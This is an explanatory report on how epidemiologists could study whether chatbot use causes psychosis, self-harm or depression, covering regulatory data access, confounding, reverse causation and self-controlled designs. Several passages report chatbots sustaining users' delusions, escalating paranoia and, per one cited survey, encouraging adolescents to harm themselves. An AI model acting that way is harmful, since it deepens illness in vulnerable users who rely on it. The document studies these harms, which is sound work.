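Nobody yet knows whether researchers can use Article 40 to obtain the conversations that matter most. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, but that many conversations never search the web. ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, only part of its audience there. The designation does not appear to separate search from chat. However, the Commission's designation of Snapchat covers the app's social network but not its private messages.

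OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a related system. If regulators disagreed, an epidemiologist studying psychosis might receive a user's questions about train times but none of the long nightly conversations about a secret mission, which are the kind of use the study needs to measure.

Article 40 also lets researchers access publicly accessible data without being vetted, but this doesn't include private conversations. Companion chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU fall outside these rules, no matter how many hours a day people spend on them. If several chatbots were designated, researchers would have to apply separately for each one.

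#### How the process has worked so far

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by September the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

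Other researchers have been less successful. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team filed on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team received a refusal on 19 February 2026. Although two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, the regulator found that the application failed five of seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests and data security. A request for intimate conversations linked to psychiatric records would probably face closer scrutiny.

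Researchers whose applications are approved cannot share the data with journal reviewers or with colleagues not covered by the application, and they must apply again to use the data for another project. These restrictions protect users, but they slow independent checks because a second team that doubted a finding would have to submit its own application.

### Reporting duties in the United States

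#### California's Senate Bill 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. The law defines these chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Operators must report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

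An epidemiologist could use the reports to compare companies' safety procedures, but not to estimate a risk. The law requires operators to report the number of referrals, not the number of people referred. If an operator reported 100,000 referrals, 100,000 people might have received one each, or 5,000 people 20 each. The operator does not have to report how many users it has, how long they use the chatbot or what happened to them afterwards. The law also forbids operators to include any identifiers in the reports, which protects users but prevents researchers from linking the reports to health records.

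The number of referrals could rise because more users were suicidal, the chatbot had more users or the company had improved its detection. A company that missed most suicidal messages would report a misleadingly low number. Section 22605 may be more useful to researchers, because it lets people injured by a violation sue, and their lawsuits could uncover more logs.

#### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

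In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The agency used its power to conduct broad studies that don't have a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply.

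The FTC asked how the companies measure harm before and after releasing a chatbot, and how they use what people tell the chatbot. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the agency also requested monthly numbers of complaints, broken down by topic and age group. With monthly rather than yearly figures, researchers could check whether complaints rose after a particular update. The complaints would still have the same weaknesses as other spontaneous reports. Any unpublished company research in the replies on the health of teenage users could be more informative.

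As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings, and outside researchers will see the companies' replies only if it does. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports a more recent FTC investigation, which also gives epidemiologists no right to the data the agency collects.

#### Adverse-event reporting

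American legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). But no national system requires chatbot companies to report suspected cases of psychosis or self-harm the way drug companies report suspected side effects. The EU's rules on serious AI incidents, described earlier, cover only some systems and leave out many harms.

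Gorijavolu and colleagues propose requiring companies to monitor, after release, chatbots that give health guidance, report regularly on their safety and collect data on real use. They point to medical devices, where American regulators can already order manufacturers to collect safety data on certain products after they go on sale. They also propose stable version identifiers and legal protection for researchers who test chatbots independently.

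A reporting rule would be more useful to epidemiologists if companies also had to publish the number of users by age, hours of use and model version. Suppose a company reported 40 suspected cases of psychosis among users of one version and 20 among users of another. If the first version had four million users and the second had one million, the first would have half as many reported cases per user. Even these rates would depend on how many cases the company heard about, so researchers would still need hospital records to find unreported cases.

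## Confounding and reverse causation

With complete conversation logs linked to health records, researchers could identify intensive chatbot users who later became ill, but they could not tell whether those people would have become ill anyway. People who talk to a chatbot for hours a day differ from other people in ways that affect their health, and some may use it that much because they are already becoming ill.

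### Why people at risk may use chatbots more

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why vulnerable people might use chatbots more. People with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely and isolated, which makes frequent or long conversations with a chatbot more likely. Someone with social anxiety can talk to a chatbot without risking rejection. Others may turn to one while they wait for psychotherapy.

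Isolation alone could make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. As an illustration, suppose that a tenth of a population of ten million is isolated and has five times everyone else's risk of psychosis. Suppose also that 20% of isolated people use chatbots intensively, compared with 3% of others, and that chatbots have no effect on that risk.

| | Intensive users | First episodes in a year | Everyone else | First episodes in a year |
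|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 200,000 | 200 | 800,000 | 800 |
| Not isolated | 270,000 | 54 | 8,730,000 | 1,746 |
| Total | 470,000 | 254 | 9,530,000 | 2,546 |

Intensive users have 54.0 first episodes per 100,000 and everyone else has 26.7, a risk ratio of 2.0. But whether or not people use chatbots intensively, the risk is 100 per 100,000 for those who are isolated and 20 per 100,000 for those who are not. The whole difference is due to isolated people making up 43% of intensive users and only 8% of everyone else.

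In reverse causation, the illness changes how someone uses a chatbot. Milder symptoms can precede a diagnosis of schizophrenia by years. During that time a person may sleep badly, avoid friends and look for an explanation of strange experiences, and any of these could lead to hours of chatbot use at night. A suicidal crisis can change chatbot use within hours. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey of German outpatients, one patient described chatting with a chatbot while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". A chat log would show chatbot use shortly before the attempt, although the suicidal intention came first.

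There is some evidence that symptoms can come first. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, partly because people wanted company or escape.

Illness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a language model played a user and another played a chatbot. Paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. This simulation shows only that the text can escalate, because a model playing a paranoid person has no illness to worsen. In logs from real users with delusions, Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did most to sustain delusional content. Evidence that symptoms came first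 therefore does not rule out harm from the chatbot, which may still have made a mild illness severe.

### Drawing the causes as a diagram

Epidemiologists often draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, before they choose what to adjust for. If arrows run from isolation to both chatbot use and psychosis, isolation is a confounder. If an arrow runs from chatbot use to sleep loss and another from sleep loss to psychosis, sleep loss is a mediator, a step on the causal path. The arrows are assumptions that other researchers can dispute.

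A causal diagram of chatbot use and psychosis should include six factors, each of which may affect the risk of psychosis or the chance that a doctor diagnoses it.

| Factor | How it might affect chatbot use | How chatbot use might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Young adults may use chatbots more | Not at all |
| Prior illness | Distress leads people to seek support | Bad advice about medication could cause a relapse |
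| Isolation | People want company | Less time with other people |
| Sleep loss | More waking hours at night | Conversations that go on all night |
| Drug use | Stimulants keep people awake | Advice about drugs could change use |
| Access to care | People without a therapist may try a chatbot | People may see a therapist less often |

Age is the only simple confounder, because chatbot use cannot change it. The others can be confounders if they precede chatbot use, or mediators if they result from it. Sleep loss is probably the most important. Morrin and colleagues found it in 15.7% of the 185 accounts of chatbot-linked harm they collected, but short accounts rarely establish whether it began before the long conversations.

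Adjusting for a mediator can hide real harm. Suppose the yearly risk of psychosis is 120 per 100,000 in people who lose a lot of sleep and 20 per 100,000 in everyone else, and that intensive chatbot use raises the proportion who lose sleep from 10% to 40% but has no other effect. Intensive use would then double the risk, from 30 to 60 per 100,000 (0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 20). If researchers compared intensive users only with people who lost as much sleep, the risk ratio would be 1, and they would wrongly conclude that chatbots were harmless.

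The result could even fall below 1, making chatbot use appear protective. People who lie awake without using a chatbot must have some other reason, such as a stimulant or the start of mania, which may itself raise the risk of psychosis. Among people who sleep badly, those who do not use chatbots could therefore be at higher risk than those who do. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. It can occur whenever researchers select people by, or adjust for, something that is affected by both the exposure and another cause of the illness.

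Researchers should record the timing of sleep and chatbot use, then adjust for sleep before a period of intensive use but not for sleep during or after it. If poor sleep in March leads to chatbot use in April, which leads to poor sleep in May, averaging sleep over the whole spring would mix cause and effect. With monthly records, researchers could weight each person by how likely their chatbot use was in a particular month, based on their sleep and use in earlier months.

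### What surveys can say about direction

Buck and Maheux analysed survey responses on psychosis risk and AI use from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, collected online in July 2025. They scored risk with a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms and the distress they cause. Among the 846 people who had used generative AI, 22.0% of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83). The odds ratio for having six or more conversations a day was 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25). The abstract also lists sessions of more than 30 minutes as a difference, but the odds ratio in the full results is only 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08), which is compatible with no difference.

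These odds ratios are unadjusted, even for age or loneliness. Over a quarter of the sample scored as being at elevated risk, and most of them will never have a psychotic episode, so the survey links frequent use with mild symptoms rather than illness. Buck and Maheux say that symptoms might increase use, use might increase symptoms, or something else might increase both.

A survey of 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 did adjust for other factors. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), 638 people used AI for mental health support in a typical week and 99 were heavy users. The adjusted odds ratios were:

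| | Any weekly use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety | 1.71 (1.36 to 2.15) | 1.58 (0.99 to 2.52) |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 1.03 (0.78 to 1.36) | 2.42 (1.49 to 3.95) |

Ueda and colleagues found that people with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use AI for support, but much more likely to use it heavily. The estimate depends on only 99 people, and "heavy" included anyone who used AI for support every day, even for a few minutes. The study used symptoms to predict AI use, not the reverse. It asked about suicidal thoughts over the past year and AI use in a typical week, so either could have come first.

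The model also adjusted for whether people were seeing a counsellor. Of the 511 AI users who had ever seen one, 28.4% said they had gone less often since they began using AI for support, and 14.3% said more often. If AI replaced some of those visits, a study of its effect on suicidal thoughts should not adjust for current counselling, because the lost visits would be part of the effect.

Diel and colleagues questioned 812 first-time visitors to a psychotherapy clinic in western Germany, of whom 245 had used a chatbot for mental health. The odds ratio for an eating disorder was 1.68 (1.20 to 2.36) for users compared with non-users, but it fell to 0.99 (0.65 to 1.50) after adjustment for age, sex, education and other diagnoses. Age explained most of the change, since users were nine years younger on average. For anxiety disorders, the odds ratio hardly changed, from 1.72 to 1.75 (1.14 to 2.70).

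Age therefore does not explain the association with anxiety, but the survey cannot show whether anxious people seek out chatbots or become more anxious by using them. Patients reported whether they had ever used a chatbot for mental health, not whether they had done so before their illness began. All of them had come to a clinic for treatment, so anything that leads both to chatbot use and to a clinic visit could distort the comparison. Only five had a psychotic disorder, too few to draw conclusions about psychosis.

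The largest of these surveys, reported in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), covered 20,847 American adults in spring 2025. People who used AI daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (1.15 to 1.46) after adjustment for age, income and other background factors. On a 27-point depression scale, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused depression, one might expect the heaviest users to score highest. The researchers had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and differences in these could account for an association this small.

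### Studies that followed users over time

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), the same team examined whether frequent AI use led to more depressive symptoms later. Between June 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 19,099 American adults and questioned 3,109 of them again. People who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower for depression at follow-up than the others (−0.94 to 0.59), so the study found no sign that AI made people more depressed. The researchers suggest that confounding may explain earlier associations, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

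This is better evidence about the direction of causation than a single survey, but 84% of the original participants did not return, and people who became severely ill may have been among them. The "high-frequency" users also included office workers who used AI to write emails. If 15% of those who returned were frequent users, as at the start, there were about 470 of them. At the illustrative incidence of 25 per 100,000 person-years, a group that size would have about one first episode of psychosis every eight or nine years. A study can therefore find no average effect on depression and still be too small to detect an effect on rare psychosis.

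Research has found signs that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the researchers measured emotional isolation with one question, an increase in social chatbot use predicted greater isolation later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

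Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and companions, and 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later. They did find an indirect link, in which people who continued to use chatbots intensively spent less time with others and reported lower well-being. But they measured current use, time with others and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people might have withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to a chatbot.

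A randomised trial can avoid this problem, but only for the factors that researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the mode of communication and the type of conversation, and found no overall difference between the groups. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes, but because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, this finding is as open to confounding as one from a survey.

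### Adjusting for measured confounders

The simplest way to deal with a confounder is restriction, which means studying only people who are alike on that factor. In the example of isolation, a study limited to people who are not isolated would find the correct risk ratio of 1. A study of psychosis could exclude everyone with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but it would then reveal little about people with such a diagnosis, who may be the most vulnerable to chatbots.

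Matching cases with similar controls keeps both groups in the study, but it becomes impractical with many factors, because few controls match a case on all of them. Regression adjusts for several factors at once:

ln(odds of illness) = b₀ + b₁ × intensive use + b₂ × isolation + b₃ × age + …

The adjusted odds ratio for intensive use is exp(b₁), which is accurate only if the equation has the right form. For example, if the risk rises until age 22 and then falls, fitting a straight line for age will leave some confounding. A study with few exposed cases, such as the 48 in the earlier worked example, also cannot reliably adjust for many factors.

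A propensity score combines the measured factors into one number, the probability that someone with those characteristics uses chatbots intensively. In the example, it is 0.20 for isolated people and 0.03 for everyone else. Researchers can match people with similar scores, or weight each intensive user by 1 ÷ score and each person who is not an intensive user by 1 ÷ (1 − score). An isolated intensive user then counts as 5 people, and an intensive user who is not isolated counts as about 33. After weighting, intensive users and other people have the same proportion of isolated people and the same risk, 28 per 100,000, so the risk ratio is 1. In a case-control study, researchers would estimate the score from the controls, because cases are far more common in the study than in the population.

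*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied causal methods to social media posts collected over time. Using posts avoids some errors of memory but does not provide diagnoses.

None of these methods can adjust for a factor that researchers did not record, and errors in the recorded factors also leave some confounding. If a questionnaire identified 70% of isolated people and wrongly classed 10% of the others as isolated (again illustrative), adjustment would reduce the false risk ratio only from 2.0 to about 1.65. A later section explains how to estimate the possible effect of unmeasured confounders.

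### An example from hallucinogens

Research on hallucinogens such as LSD shows how much adjustment can change a result. Researchers used American insurance claims from 2015 to 2019 to compare 6,184 people who had a hospital admission related to hallucinogens with 267,282 whose admission was related to another substance. They looked for a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder between 30 days and six months later. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the two groups received a diagnosis, fell as the researchers adjusted for more factors.

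| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.22 (1.19 to 1.25) |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 1.12 (1.09 to 1.15) |
| Earlier psychotic disorder, other clinical history and demographics | 0.97 (0.95 to 1.00) |

Before admission, 19.2% of the hallucinogen group had a psychotic disorder, compared with 6.3% of the other group. Many of the later diagnoses probably reflected an existing illness. A chatbot study that didn't record psychiatric history could make the same mistake and attribute illnesses to chatbot use when they began before it.

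A final ratio near 1 means only that the two groups had similar risks after adjustment. It does not show that hallucinogens are harmless, because the comparison group had used other substances, some of which can also cause psychosis. Adjusting for earlier psychosis may also have hidden part of the harm. Some patients had probably taken hallucinogens for years before the admission that brought them into the study, and that use could have caused the earlier psychosis.

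The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the six months after admission, 16.4% of the hallucinogen group and 6.6% of the other group had a psychosis diagnosis, a ratio of about 2.5, much larger than the unadjusted hazard ratio of 1.22. About 1,000 people in the hallucinogen group had a later diagnosis, which should give a confidence interval of roughly 1.15 to 1.30, wider than the reported 1.19 to 1.25. The model may have counted repeated events in the same person. The fall from 1.22 to 0.97 still illustrates confounding by earlier illness, but the precise values are uncertain.

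Overadjustment could be a similar problem in studies of chatbots. Suppose a study examines intensive use in 2026 and adjusts for depression diagnosed in 2025. If someone began using chatbots intensively in 2024, that use might have caused the depression. Researchers should adjust for illness before the person's first intensive use, and report separately how the result changes when they add later diagnoses.

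### Ignoring use just before the illness

If early symptoms increase chatbot use, researchers can leave out the period just before diagnosis. This is called lagging the exposure. Suppose 10% of 500 cases and 10% of 1,000 controls had used chatbots intensively for years, without any effect. In the last three months, another 15% of cases began because of their symptoms, as did another 1% of controls (all illustrative). Counting all use up to the diagnosis gives

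OR = (125 × 890) ÷ (110 × 375) = 2.7

If researchers ignore the last three months, 10% of each group is exposed and the odds ratio is 1.

A three-month lag would not be enough if the symptoms began a year earlier, so researchers should repeat the analysis with several lags. An odds ratio that stays at 2 with lags of 3, 6 and 12 months would be hard to attribute to early symptoms, unless those symptoms had lasted longer than a year. A ratio that falls to 1 is harder to interpret, because either reverse causation or a chatbot that causes harm quickly would produce it. Ms. A became psychotic within days of the conversations about her brother, and a three-month lag would discard all of those conversations.

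Lagging is even less useful for suicide, because a crisis and any chatbot influence may occur on the same day. Researchers would need to know whether suicidal thoughts began before or after a conversation. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, no prospective study has examined how chatbot use affects young people's suicide risk. Designs that compare the same person at different times may help, and the next section covers them.

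### Comparing heavy users by purpose

People who use chatbots for hours a day may share traits, such as insomnia or a lot of free time, that are less common among lighter users. Comparing heavy users who, for example, want companionship with those who write software removes some of these differences. Both groups should have a raised risk if long hours alone are harmful, but the risk should be higher in the companionship group if emotional conversations are the danger.

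Surveys suggest that the association between AI use and depressive symptoms depends on what people use AI for. In Perlis and colleagues' survey of 20,847 adults, personal use was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and overall frequency of AI use. Students who used AI to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more. But symptoms were slightly more strongly associated with using AI for programming and writing assistance than for companionship, perhaps because students under pressure need more help with their work.

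People choose what they use a chatbot for, just as they choose how much to use it. Those who seek companionship are probably lonelier than those who want help with code, so researchers would still need to adjust for how lonely users were before they started using the chatbot.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an exposure or outcome for which a study should find no effect. If the study finds an association anyway, something other than causation must be producing it.

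For chatbots, a good negative control outcome is a psychiatric admission in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If people who used chatbots intensively in 2026 were twice as likely as others to have had such an admission, chatbots could not have caused the difference. A similar ratio for new illnesses after 2026 would then be weak evidence of harm. The hallucinogen study made a similar comparison and found that psychotic disorders were already three times as common in the hallucinogen group before the admission.

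A negative control must share the confounders that worry the researchers. Finding no association between chatbot use and appendicitis would not be reassuring, because isolation and earlier psychosis probably have little effect on appendicitis.

Negative control exposures are harder to choose. Watching films alone late at night may appeal to the same isolated, sleepless people, but films do not reply to a viewer's delusions. If heavy film watching had the same odds ratio as heavy chatbot use, the chatbot's replies would probably not explain the association. But films can also keep people awake, so this comparison could not rule out harm through lost sleep. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for social media use in their survey, and the association between AI use and depression did not change. However, how often people used social media was unrelated to how often they used AI, so adjusting for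 it could hardly have revealed confounding by general online habits.

### Imitating a randomised trial

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as they can with existing data. Perlis and colleagues used this method in their follow-up study of depression. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* sets out such a protocol in a table, following a reporting guideline called TARGET. A protocol for chatbots and psychosis might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

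| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation with linked data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 16 to 35, no earlier psychosis or antipsychotic medication, no intensive chatbot use in the past six months | The same, from health records and logs |
| Strategies | At least 60 hours of chatbot use a month, or less than 10 | The same, from each person's use in one month |
| Assignment | Random | Adjust for age, sex, earlier illness, isolation, sleep, drug use and access to care before that month |
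| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | First day after that month, for everyone still free of psychosis |
| Outcome | First episode of psychosis, diagnosed without knowledge of chatbot use | The same, from psychiatric services |
| End of follow-up | First episode, death, emigration or two years | The same |
| Comparison | Risk in the two assigned groups | Risk by use in the starting month, even if use later changes |
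| Analysis | Risk ratio and risk difference | The same, after weighting by propensity score |

Health records and logs rarely describe isolation or sleep, so participants would also have to answer questions before each starting month.

The main advantage is that eligibility, exposure and follow-up start in the right order. A less careful study might define intensive users as people who kept up intensive use for six months, but count follow-up from their first day. Suppose 200,000 people started, the chatbot had no effect, and 50 of them had a first episode within a year, 25 in each half. The 25 who became ill in the first half would never qualify as intensive users, so the study would find 25 cases instead of 50, and intensive use would appear to halve the risk.

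A study can start a new trial every month and let people who have not yet used a chatbot intensively join again, which makes better use of the data. *The Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination on Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression* used the same approach, letting people who were still unvaccinated enter the next trial. The confidence intervals must account for the fact that one person may appear in several trials.

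Further analyses could test for reverse causation. In the study of diet, the researchers planned to repeat their analysis without people who already had depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at the start. A chatbot study could similarly exclude people who reported unusual beliefs or recent sleep loss. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with a starting period of a week instead of a month, because the protocol above misses anyone who becomes psychotic during the first month of intensive use.

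The emulation needs about as many people as a real trial: roughly 94,000 in each group to detect a doubling of the one-year risk from 25 to 50 per 100,000. Researchers could reduce the work by obtaining detailed logs only for the cases and a sample of controls, but they would still need to know who was eligible.

Emulating a trial cannot replace randomisation when important confounders are missing from the data. Researchers tested this with heart failure drugs whose effects were known from randomised trials, using four methods of adjustment that included propensity score matching and a deep learning model. All four recovered the true effect in simulated data that contained every confounder, but none reproduced the trial results in data from real patients. In a chatbot study, researchers could follow the protocol perfectly and still mistake the effect of loneliness for the effect of the chatbot.

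### When chatbots help some users and harm others

Confounding can also make a helpful chatbot look harmful. People often seek support when they are most distressed, just as patients take medicine because they are ill. If people who turn to a chatbot have four times the usual risk of self-harm, and the conversation reduces their risk by a quarter, a simple comparison with everyone else would still give a risk ratio of 3 (illustrative figures). Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. A fair comparison would be with equally distressed people who did not use a chatbot.

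Dohnány and colleagues cite some users' reports of greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Of the 121 German outpatients who had used a chatbot in a crisis, 39 found it helpful and 82 did not. These answers don't show how their risk changed, because a comforting conversation might delay treatment and an unhelpful one might do no damage. Referrals to crisis services may also have less effect than they appear to. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported contacting a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested.

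Other users report direct harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Four of the 100 German patients who described their experiences in writing had used chatbots for calorie tracking or weight loss in connection with an eating disorder. The chatbot may have seemed useful to them while making their illness worse.

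An average can hide such differences completely. As an illustration, suppose a million distressed people use chatbots, and 5,000 of them would otherwise need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year. If the chatbot reduces the risk by a quarter for 80% of the million users and doubles it for the other 20%, the total is still 5,000, assuming both groups had the same initial risk.

| | Cases without chatbots | Cases with chatbots |
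|---|---|---|
| 800,000 people helped | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 200,000 people harmed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The overall risk ratio is 1, although the chatbot prevents 1,000 cases and causes 1,000 others. If a company could identify the people the chatbot harms, it might prevent that harm without withdrawing support from the people it helps.

To find such groups, researchers must compare effects in people with and without, for example, earlier psychosis, severe isolation or suicidal thoughts. As with definitions of chatbot use, they should choose these groups in advance to avoid chance findings. They also need far more participants. Even with two equally large groups, detecting a difference in effect between them takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

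In their emulated trial, Perlis and colleagues used an algorithm called a causal forest to look for groups in which AI use affected depression differently, and found no significant variation (p = 0.81). With 3,109 people, the algorithm could have detected a large effect in a common group, but not in a very rare one. If one frequent user in 1,000 had a 15-point increase in their depression score, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.015 points.

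Effects may also depend on the amount of use. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use of AI could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. If so, a regression that assumes a straight line would average the two effects and might show none. Researchers should estimate the risk separately for several levels of use. People who never use chatbots should be their own group, because illness or lack of access may be why they don't use them.

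## Comparing people with themselves and using changes to the chatbots

Comparing each person with themselves at another time removes constant differences between people, such as genes, childhood experiences and family history, even if researchers haven't measured them. Researchers can also study changes that a company or government imposed on users, because users did not choose when those changes happened.

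### The case-crossover design

In a case-crossover study, researchers compare each person's exposure just before the outcome with the same person's exposure earlier. For hospital-treated self-harm, they might compare the seven days before someone arrived at hospital with seven days a month earlier. Chat logs could show whether the person used a chatbot intensively in either week.

For illustration, suppose 200 people had the following pattern of use:

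| | Intensive use in the earlier week | No intensive use in the earlier week |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive use in the week before self-harm | 25 | 30 |
| No intensive use in the week before self-harm | 15 | 130 |

The calculation is the same as for matched pairs of cases and controls, except that both members of each pair are the same person:

OR = exposed only in the risk period ÷ exposed only in the comparison period = 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0

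The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.7. The 155 people whose use was the same in both weeks do not affect the result. A family history of suicide cannot affect it either, because each person has the same family history in both weeks.

Researchers can make the estimate more precise by adding earlier comparison periods. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of these designs, describes a Hong Kong study of an antibiotic and heart attacks. The study compared the 14 days before each heart attack with 100 other periods of the same length. In a chatbot study, 100 such periods would go back almost four years, to when far fewer people used chatbots.

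#### Correcting for rising use

Even comparing people with themselves just one month earlier can mislead if chatbot use is rising. Suppose intensive use has no effect on self-harm, but the number of intensive users among 10,000 cases rises from 1,000 (10%) to 1,100 (11%) between the two periods. If 900 people started and 800 stopped, the odds ratio would be about 1.1. If only 200 started and 100 stopped, it would be 2.0, despite the same overall increase. The bias is worse when most people who start using chatbots intensively continue.

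A case-time-control study measures this trend in people who did not have the outcome. Researchers give each control the date of a case's self-harm and compare the control's use in the same two weeks. Suppose 24 controls used chatbots intensively only in the later week and 16 only in the earlier one. Then

adjusted OR = (30 ÷ 15) ÷ (24 ÷ 16) = 2.0 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33

The interval now runs from 0.55 to 3.2, because the estimate includes the random variation in both groups.

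This correction works only if chatbot use would have risen equally among cases and controls in the absence of any chatbot effect. If people who are about to harm themselves turn to chatbots because they feel worse, their use will rise faster than the controls' use. Bots and colleagues describe a variant that uses future cases as controls. Someone who harmed themselves in November could serve as a control for someone who did so in March. Their long-term problems may be more alike than those of a case and an ordinary control, but the person who harmed themselves in November may not yet have been in crisis in March.

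### The self-controlled case series

In a self-controlled case series, researchers compare how often the outcome occurs during exposed and unexposed time in the same people. Exposed time might be the four weeks after someone first uses a chatbot intensively. Suppose 100 people each had one event during a year of observation, with 14 events in those four weeks and 86 in the other 48 (illustrative figures). The rate ratio is

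(14 ÷ 4) ÷ (86 ÷ 48) = 1.95

with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. If exposure had no effect, about eight of the 100 events would fall in the four-week period by chance.

The statistical method takes as given that each person had an event and estimates only when it happened. *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series, case-crossover design* gives the expected number of events for one person in period k as

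λₖ = tₖ × exp(φ + βxₖ)

where tₖ is the length of the period, φ represents that person's underlying risk, and xₖ is 1 if the period is exposed and 0 if it is not. The rate ratio, R, is exp(β). For someone who had one event, the probability that it fell in period k is that period's expected number divided by the total for all periods:

P(event in period k) = tₖ exp(φ + βxₖ) ÷ Σⱼ tⱼ exp(φ + βxⱼ) = tₖ exp(βxₖ) ÷ Σⱼ tⱼ exp(βxⱼ)

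The person's underlying risk, exp(φ), multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Among people who had an event and had the same periods of exposure, someone with ten times the usual risk all year is as likely as anyone else to have had the event in the exposed weeks.

In the example, that probability is 4R ÷ (4R + 48). Multiplying the probabilities for all 100 people gives the conditional likelihood:

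L(R) = [4R ÷ (4R + 48)]¹⁴ × [48 ÷ (4R + 48)]⁸⁶

The likelihood is highest when 4R ÷ (4R + 48) equals 14%, which again gives R = 1.95. *Use of Fixed Effects Models to Analyze Self-Controlled Case Series Data* credits this approach to Farrington (1995). People who never had the outcome contribute nothing to the likelihood, so researchers do not need their data.

Rising chatbot use is less of a problem for this method than for a case-crossover study, because this method takes the dates of exposure as given. But researchers must adjust for changes in the risk of the outcome over time. For example, someone observed from age 16 to 20 would have a rising risk of psychosis even without a chatbot. Researchers can adjust for this by dividing each person's time into age bands and seasons and estimating their effects too.

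### What studies of methylphenidate found

Psychiatrists have already used the case series to test whether a medicine causes psychosis. Regulators had received reports of hallucinations and psychosis in people taking methylphenidate, the stimulant that Ms. A took. In *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations*, Man, Coghill and colleagues (2016) searched Hong Kong's public hospital records for patients aged 6 to 19. Of the 20,586 who had received the drug, 103 had a first psychotic event during the study, 25 of them while taking it.

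After adjustment for age and season, the rate of psychotic events during treatment was 1.02 times the rate at other times (0.53 to 1.97). But in the 90 days before treatment, when the drug could not have caused the events, the rate was 4.64 times as high as at other times (2.17 to 9.92). Man and colleagues suggest that emerging symptoms led families to seek psychiatric help, which resulted in both a diagnosis of psychosis and a prescription.

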